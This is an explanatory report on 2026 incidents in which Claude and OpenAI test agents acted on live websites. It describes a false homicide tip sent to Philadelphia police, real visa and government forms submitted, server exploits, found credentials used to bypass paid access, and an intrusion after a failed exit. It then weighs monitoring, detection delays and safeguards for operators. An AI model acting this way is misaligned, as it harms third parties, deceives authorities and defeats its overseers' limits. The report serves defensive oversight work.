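Incident reports can show how long a real mistake stays in the records before anyone opens the run. The most relevant report for web agents is Anthropic's of 9 October 2026, which describes tests and internal work in which Claude models submitted real forms and got around restrictions on live websites. Anthropic found most of these cases by searching transcripts, its records of what a model read, wrote and did during a run. In a passage in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), the company says it began these searches in July with its hacking exercises and later extended them to ordinary web tests.

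### A false tip in a murder case

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model submitted a message there at 11:27 p.m. In the message, the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near a street that the page mentioned. The page described no suspect, as the trade publication Search Engine Journal notes. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

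No site had blocked the agent and no step had failed. Its instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid sending forms. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of. Even if the shop's owner forbids changes to the account and orders above the cap, the agent could still send the wholesaler a complaint about a delivery that never happened. It would be safer to list the state-changing actions the agent may take and have the harness block all others.

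The police website's spam filter caught the message, for reasons officials did not explain, so it never reached investigators. The police learned of the false tip only on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. Anthropic had found the run on 28 September, 72 days after the submission, and took another nine days to notify them. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

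Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example text and not trying to deceive anyone, but says its view may change. The company's investigation of its hacking exercises showed that a transcript is weak evidence of a model's motives. It is much better evidence of what the model did, and in October Anthropic could still quote the message almost word for word.

### Forms that nobody meant to send

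In another test, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that this happened several times in the same evaluation.

Anyone who tests an agent on a copy of a website faces this risk. If the shop's vendor tests paint orders on a copy of the wholesaler's site and the copy crashes, an agent that behaved like the research model would place real orders. The vendor therefore has to block the test machine from reaching the live site, in addition to giving the agent the copy's address.

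On another form, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. It had apparently misjudged which click was the last one, and a more strongly worded instruction would not necessarily prevent that. A "Continue" button may open a review page on one shop's site and place the order on another. The harness can prevent this mistake more reliably by holding back any request that sends form data until a rule or a person approves it.

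The US State Department has described a case that may be one of these. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish article relaying reporting by Axios, says that, by the department's account, an Anthropic test model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them and reported no breach of its systems.

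PJ Media, a partisan site, dates the 19 applications to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026. TVN24 writes that Anthropic detected the incidents in late September, and the company told the department on 8 October. The applications therefore went unnoticed for one to two months or more than a year, depending on which date is right. Anthropic's report does not name the agency whose real form the research model submitted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the visa applications belong to that case.

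### Getting around restrictions

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish the task as given. Search Engine Journal and Mint give these examples:

| Task | Obstacle | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Run a calculation with a university's public analysis tool | The tool returned an error | Exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server and finished the calculation |
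| Identify the location in a photograph with the help of a local government's property map | Limited ability to click through web pages | Used access credentials it found on the site to get map data that normally costs money |
| Internal work for an Anthropic researcher | A state agency charged for access to its data | Used a credential from the agency's public dashboard to query the database without paying |
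| Tasks that involved fetching web pages | Length limits in some of Anthropic's own tools | Used link-shortening services to get around the limits |

A check of the results alone could pass all of these runs, because the calculation was complete and the data was genuine. Only a monitor that looks for workarounds would flag them. The comparison with the wholesaler's list protects the shop against a missing order, but it would not reveal that the agent had opened pages the wholesaler reserves for other customers.

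The database case is the closest to commercial use, because someone at the company was using the model for work, not testing it. Search Engine Journal also reports that Anthropic observed that many of its cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. An agent most needs to stop and say what it could not do on tasks like these.

### The batch that the first search missed

Anthropic's searches followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, a few days after it happened. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, according to a letter to Anthropic from the US congressman Greg Casar.

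The review covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, one of which had gone undetected since April. Anthropic acknowledged in its July report that it had not known about the open internet connection until this review, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

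An AI agent did the search and missed a batch of transcripts from exercises that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. The batch recorded a fourth intrusion, in January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In this fourth case, the model first tried to stop. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had accidentally disabled its practice target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to exit the task eight times, but the exit did not work. It then looked for other ways to finish, broke into a machine that belonged to someone else, viewed one person's personal information and changed system settings.

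An operator could catch this with a simple rule that needs no language model. If an agent tries to end its run and the run continues, the harness should shut it down and alert someone. The shop's vendor should also test whether the agent can end its run, because an agent that cannot leave a failed checkout may keep clicking.

After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

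People could not have done this second stage. Reading 9.2 million transcripts at four minutes each would take about 613,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 300 people. The runs behind the intrusions would need far more than four minutes each, because they lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

Even a search of this size can miss behaviour it was not designed to find. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip. It was searching for incidents as serious as the intrusions, and a message sent through a public form does not resemble one, so the search could have missed the tip even if that transcript was in the collection. Anthropic later broadened the search to milder cases, in which a model had interacted with real websites in ways the company did not intend.

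### How long the mistakes went unnoticed

OpenAI has had similar delays. TVN24 reports that OpenAI models intruded into government websites in Australia and the United States. In one case, they accessed a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the government on 10 September. It also sent notices to more than 100 organisations.

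| Incident in 2026 | Date | When the company found it | When it told those affected or the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early Opus 4.6 | January | August, after 6 to 8 months | By 9 September |
| One of the intrusions disclosed in July | April | July, after about 3 months | Reached at least two of the three organisations by the end of July |
| One visa application | May | Late September, after 4 to 5 months | 8 October |
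| Access to the Medicare portal | June | August, after 1 to 3 months | 10 September |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after about a week | Hugging Face already knew |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September, after 72 days | 7 October |

OpenAI found the attack on Hugging Face fastest, but Hugging Face had noticed it first. The disclosure that followed came just before Anthropic's review, so Hugging Face's alarm may also have helped uncover intrusions at other organisations.

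According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, two of the three organisations in the July disclosure said they had not detected the activity themselves, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. A single false message is harder still to detect, because a website receives the same form data whether a person or an agent fills in the fields, and the Philadelphia police have no access to Anthropic's transcripts.

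A check for form submissions could have shortened the delay considerably. A web agent's vendor can have software list every request that sent form data to an unapproved site, and review the list each morning. In Anthropic's test, the list might have been long because the instructions allowed the model to submit forms. The shop's list should normally be empty, since its agent has no reason to submit anything except to the wholesaler.

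These delays also affect how long an operator should keep records. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after two months, it would have lost the one with the false tip ten days before it found the run. Even keeping transcripts for six months, the EU AI Act's minimum, would not have been long enough to save the January one. The shop should therefore run every check it has on old screenshots before deleting them. It should also keep a compact list of all forms the agent submitted, with the site, the time and the text.

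### When the duty to report begins

Anthropic told the police 81 days after the night of the submission and nine days after the discovery. The police count the delay from the submission. The Next Web points out that Europe's duties to report serious AI incidents begin only when a company knows about an incident, and describes Anthropic's September assessment as an account of "how expensive knowing is". Under such rules, a company has less to report if it never searches its records.

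The US government has taken a stricter tone but has not resolved this. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body that coordinates AI policy, demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate late reports. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the visa applications prompted the force's first action. According to TVN24, the statement sets no penalties and does not explain how the force would enforce its demands. Casar has separately asked Anthropic for its internal rules on when staff must escalate an incident and when the company must inform those affected.

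A small operator such as the shop can avoid this delay with a contract that requires its vendor to check every state-changing action within a day and to report any problem within a day of finding it. A reporting deadline alone would not have helped the Philadelphia police much, because 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about the problem.

### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic told the police that it had ended the automated test behind the false tip and added a validation step for future tests. It has also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had previously done this only for hacking tests and some other high-risk ones. The company has moved some public tests offline and dropped others, and is fixing or removing training tasks that reward models for getting around restrictions.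 It is also extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*.

Some changes came earlier. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

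New software detects and blocks unwanted actions during most of Anthropic's evaluations and internal agent work. In a test, it blocked every case in the October report. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew these cases when it ran the test. Even blocking ten cases out of ten would be consistent with missing up to 26% of new, similar ones. A monitor that blocked every form submission would have stopped the false tip, but it would also have stopped every paint order, so an operator would also want to know how often the software blocks legitimate actions.

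Cutting off internet access is the more dependable measure, because it does not require software to recognise bad behaviour. Anthropic believes that the four intrusions would not have happened in properly isolated environments. The shop cannot cut off access completely, because its agent needs to use a live website, but it can restrict the agent's browser to the wholesaler's address. In the police case, a similar restriction to approved sites would have blocked the message.

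### Why the cases give no failure rate

The incidents came mostly from internal tests. In the hacking exercises, Anthropic had switched off safeguards that its released models carry, and the tasks required the models to attack something. The company calculates that Claude Fable 5's filters against hacking would have blocked the three main intrusions, and that the software that vets actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of them. A shop that rents a commercial agent may be better protected against intrusions than these cases suggest. The safeguards may do little to prevent false statements in public forms, because a filter designed to detect hacking might not flag a politely worded message to the police.

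All the figures depend on what the companies looked for and chose to publish. Anthropic judges that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact", and keeps most of the affected organisations anonymous at their request. Outsiders can check its account only where an affected party has also published one. The police statement confirms the date, the false content and the discovery in September. The State Department's numbers include a case that the public report did not identify. An expert interviewed by Reuters and cited by Mint suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents they have not detected or disclosed. That is a guess, but the batch Anthropic missed in July makes it plausible.

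The share of runs that go wrong is even harder to establish. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three intrusions across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The rate was much higher when the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on 122 hacking challenges with deliberate internet access. According to the US news station KRDO, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, or about one in twelve. Most of these runs used Mythos 5, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

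The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, but the two are not directly comparable as measures of how dangerous the agents were. Anthropic searched for actual intrusions, while the institute seems to have counted any unsanctioned action against a real target. The institute also gave every agent internet access, whereas many of Anthropic's exercises may never have offered a route to a real system. With only 122 runs, the institute's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, even if the runs were independent.

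Neither rate applies to agents that order paint or fill in forms for customers. To estimate a rate for those agents, a vendor would have to count the customer runs that could have changed something on a website, check a random sample of them against the sites' own records, and publish the count and the results of the check. Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic's October report covers only the company's own models and announces no changes to web access in its customer products. Anthropic plans to publish more cases as it searches more transcripts, including transcripts from its own everyday use of Claude.
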